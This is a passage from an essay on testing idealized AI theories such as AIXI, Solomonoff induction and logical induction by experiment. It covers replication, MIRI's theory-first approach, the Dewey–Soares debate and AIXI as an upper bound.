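Drawing tasks at random removes the designer's influence, but it can hide the effects of structure that almost never occurs at random. Researchers on satisfiability found that nearly every random problem is hard when the ratio of formulas to variables is close to a critical value. Practical problems with the same ratio vary widely in difficulty because they have such structure. Random BrainPhoque programs probably have the same limitation. Hooker's solution is to generate problems that differ in one chosen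 characteristic at a time, even if none of them look realistic. The pair of de Bruijn sequences follows this approach, since the two have the same statistics but very different shortest programs.

Sequences built to defeat the method are also worth including. One of Sterkenburg's proofs suggests a way to build them. The experimenter writes 1s until the predictor gives the next 1 a probability above one half, then writes a 0 and starts again. Against Laplace's rule, this again produces an alternating sequence, and the rule gives each 0 a probability below one half. A better predictor will detect that pattern, and the runs of 1s will become less regular.

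Any computable predictor must fail on such a sequence in one of two ways. Either it is caught out again and again forever, or at some point it never again expects a 1, although only 1s follow. Because this failure is certain, it isn't evidence against anything, but an experiment can show how soon it becomes serious. If the predictor and the recipe for the sequence together take 1,000 bits of code, exact Solomonoff induction would give the actual next symbol a probability of one half or less at most about 1,000 times. A predictor that had been caught out 5,000 times would have fallen measurably short of the ideal, on a sequence that nobody chose to favor it. The sequence is also a fair test of a different approximation, which might do well on it.

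### Replication

Researchers need to know the experimental conditions to reproduce a result, and Barr, Golden and colleagues (1995) asked for full disclosure of them in *Designing and Reporting on Computational Experiments with Heuristic Methods*. Without that disclosure, a discrepancy such as the one in MC-AIXI's AIQ scores is hard to explain.

Researchers can use an auxiliary assumption to dismiss a failed replication. Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, describes a model developed by Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins of Duke University that was meant to predict which chemotherapy would work for a patient. Over 100 patients signed up for trials based on it between 2007 and 2010. When researchers at another cancer center repeated the analysis using separate data to build and test the model, its predictions were no better than chance. Potti dismissed this result, saying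 they hadn't used his method. That was true, but a student had raised concerns that his method involved removing over half of the original samples and keeping the ones that fitted best.

When an experiment goes against AIXI, a defender can nearly always reply that it didn't run AIXI properly, since nobody can. That reply is sometimes correct, but it would be more convincing if the defender had stated before the experiment which approximation would be a fair test and which result would count against AIXI. A replication with new code would also help, because two programs written separately are unlikely to share the same bug. Bennett's comparison would be a good one to replicate first.

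### Solving the unbounded problem first

Some researchers think that testing approximations misses the purpose of the theories. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of future AI, funded or carried out much of the work on logical induction. *MIRI's Approach* (MIRI, 2015) explains that the institute looks for problems that people couldn't solve even if the challenge were far simpler, for example if they had a computer the size of Jupiter. The aim is to find the right concepts, and the resulting algorithm isn't meant to be run.

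Chess is the standard example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the last, while moves in chess do not. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. *Unbounded analysis* explains that this search is finite because the rules end a game that goes 50 moves without a pawn move or a capture, but it would still take an impossible amount of computing. Shannon also considered practical programs that played imperfectly, and it took another 46 years to get to Deep Blue, which beat the world champion. MIRI argues that someone who still shared Poe's confusion, and had no idea of a game tree, would not have been ready to write any chess program. *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (Yudkowsky, 2021) makes the same case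 for Solomonoff's method. Once we can write code that would solve a problem on an unlimited computer, we at least understand what kind of work we are trying to do.

Critics reply that chess is a favorable example. Shannon's search resembles practical chess programs, but other brute-force solutions are useless as guides to practical methods. Sorting 20 items by trying every order could take up to $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ tries, while good sorting methods need fewer than a hundred comparisons and look nothing like this search. Solomonoff induction might be more like brute-force sorting. It also differs from Shannon's search in principle, because a limited form of Shannon's search already plays tolerable chess on a real machine, whereas Solomonoff's exact method needs infinite computation. A modern Poe could accept everything Solomonoff proved and still deny that any physical machine can learn this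 way.

MIRI also argues that extensive testing is essential but not sufficient. Its example is Bird and Layzell (2002), who used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce a regular oscillation. One solution used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver, in place of the capacitors a human designer would have used, and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would never have revealed this, because nobody would have thought to simulate radio reception. The argument is sound, and all toy experiments share this weakness, since their structure is fully known only because the experimenter left everything else out. But people discovered the radio by running the search on real hardware, so the example also supports building things.

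The theory-first approach has produced some results that needed no experiment. One appears in Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, which responds to twelve anonymous reviewers who assessed three MIRI papers for a possible funder. One reviewer wanted concrete, natural examples where the new algorithm for reasoning about mathematics gave sensible probabilities and older ones didn't. Soares agreed that the lack of such examples was a weakness of the paper and offered one. The usual axioms of arithmetic include infinitely many axioms of induction. If Solomonoff's predictor receives the truth values of mathematical sentences as a string of bits, it treats these axioms as independent and gives zero probability to their all being true together, so it can't take arithmetic as given and reason from there.

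Soares also conceded that two of the papers were not particularly compelling on their own. One showed how to respect logical relations between sentences, and the other how to learn statistical patterns among them. They mattered because the obvious methods for the two tasks were incompatible, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction. This is decent evidence that research on unbounded theory can make progress by its own standards, but it doesn't show that the progress will be useful. Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose comments appear in an appendix, thought researchers must first pose a problem clearly, then solve it in unbounded form, and would only "much later" find a form that works with real machine learning.

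Some reviewers expected real systems to use heuristics instead of ideal reasoning. Soares replied that if the heuristics approximate something that wouldn't work, the approximation probably won't work well either. That is often true, but AIXI with a dogmatic prior is a counterexample, since a crude agent that sometimes acts at random will at least try the alternatives. A fault in the ideal is therefore a reason to look for the same fault in the approximation, and a small experiment is a good way to check for it.

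### Learning from working systems

One of the 2016 reviewers argued the opposing case well, writing that what matters is whether a fixed system behaves reasonably, not how it behaves in the limit. An algorithm could satisfy the limit theorems and still be certain of something it hadn't proved, as long as more computation would eventually correct it. The reviewer preferred work like double Q-learning.

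Ordinary Q-learning estimates the value of each action and takes the highest estimate as the value of the situation, which makes it too optimistic. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, so it averages 0.5. Double Q-learning keeps two independent sets of estimates and uses one to choose the action and the other to value it, so its average in this example is 0. Researchers later applied this method to large neural networks, and performance improved.

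This is probably the best model of how a toy problem can inform us about large systems. Anyone can check the two-action example by hand, and the fault carries over because large systems also take the highest of several noisy estimates, which is the only resemblance the argument requires. Soares agreed that such research is worthwhile, but expected the machine learning community to do it without MIRI's help. Soares thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to make very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning.

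Daniel Dewey, who led the Open Philanthropy Project's work on technical AI safety, assessed MIRI's theoretical program in 2017. The LessWrong post *Daniel Dewey on MIRI’s Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* recommends the assessment as a clear summary of the debate. Dewey agreed with MIRI that AIXI and Solomonoff induction are unsatisfying as descriptions of how an AI should reason. The main objection was that Dewey had found no case where anyone had used a complete, axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one. AIXI and Solomonoff induction were the obvious candidates for such a description. One might be able to describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but the description could be too far from how the network works to help anyone understand its failures. Dewey put the chance that a mature version of MIRI's program would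 significantly help at about 10%.

Soares answered that AIXI has had little influence partly because it combines ideas the field was already using, such as complexity penalties and tree search. He considered the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes better examples of useful theory. This is reasonable, although it means AIXI can't be used as evidence for the approach. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022), a survey of the arguments about the program, still described it as one of the most controversial and ambitious in AI safety.

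Grau-Moya and colleagues, and Li and Teng, have since done some of what Dewey asked for by applying the theory directly to training neural networks. Their work weakens the objection but does not fully answer it, because the gains so far are small and nobody has yet used the theory to find a fault in a deployed system that other methods had missed.

Dewey wanted enough of this research to continue for people to find out whether it was more useful than it looked, and few others would do it if MIRI stopped. Dewey therefore did not conclude that funders should support only work on existing systems. The LessWrong discussion also quotes an argument from the researcher Victoria Krakovna's website that a field should cover the range of reasonable assumptions, and that MIRI is useful because it works from a combination of assumptions that no other group is exploring. Both arguments justify continuing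 work on the theory without any claim that it is likely to be right.

### AIXI as an upper limit

*From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Hutter and Legg, avoids most of this dispute by treating AIXI as an upper bound, which doesn't require anybody to build anything like it. The paper compares the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately show how to build a modern combustion engine, and concedes that the theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI.

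The paper also explains why losing on a benchmark wouldn't count against AIXI. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a network's design and training method. Comparing it with a trained network would require first giving AIXI the same training data. Even then, a more specialized method such as a large transformer might do better on a particular set of tests. AIXI is only guaranteed to do better eventually, as the set of tests becomes broader.

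Treating AIXI as an ideal limit, like the thermodynamic limit on engines, is consistent, but it puts the theory almost entirely out of reach of experiments. The comparison is also too generous, because engineers can calculate the thermodynamic limit. An engine that works between 800 and 300 kelvin can turn at most $1 - 300/800$, or 62.5%, of its heat into work, so an engine that manages 40% reaches about two thirds of that limit. Nobody can calculate AIXI's score, which also changes with the reference machine, so we can't tell how far any system is from the limit.

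An experimenter can do this calculation for a short list of environments. Suppose an agent makes ten choices between a button that always gives a reward of 0.6 and a lever that is equally likely to give 1 every time or nothing every time. The best plan is to try the lever once and switch to the button if the lever gives nothing, which averages $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 9 \times 0.6$, or 7.7. An agent that looks only one step ahead never tries the lever, because its expected reward of 0.5 is less than 0.6, so the agent gets 6, or 78% of the maximum. This is AIXI's rule applied to two environments instead of all of them, and in a case this small an experiment can measure exactly how much reward an approximation loses.
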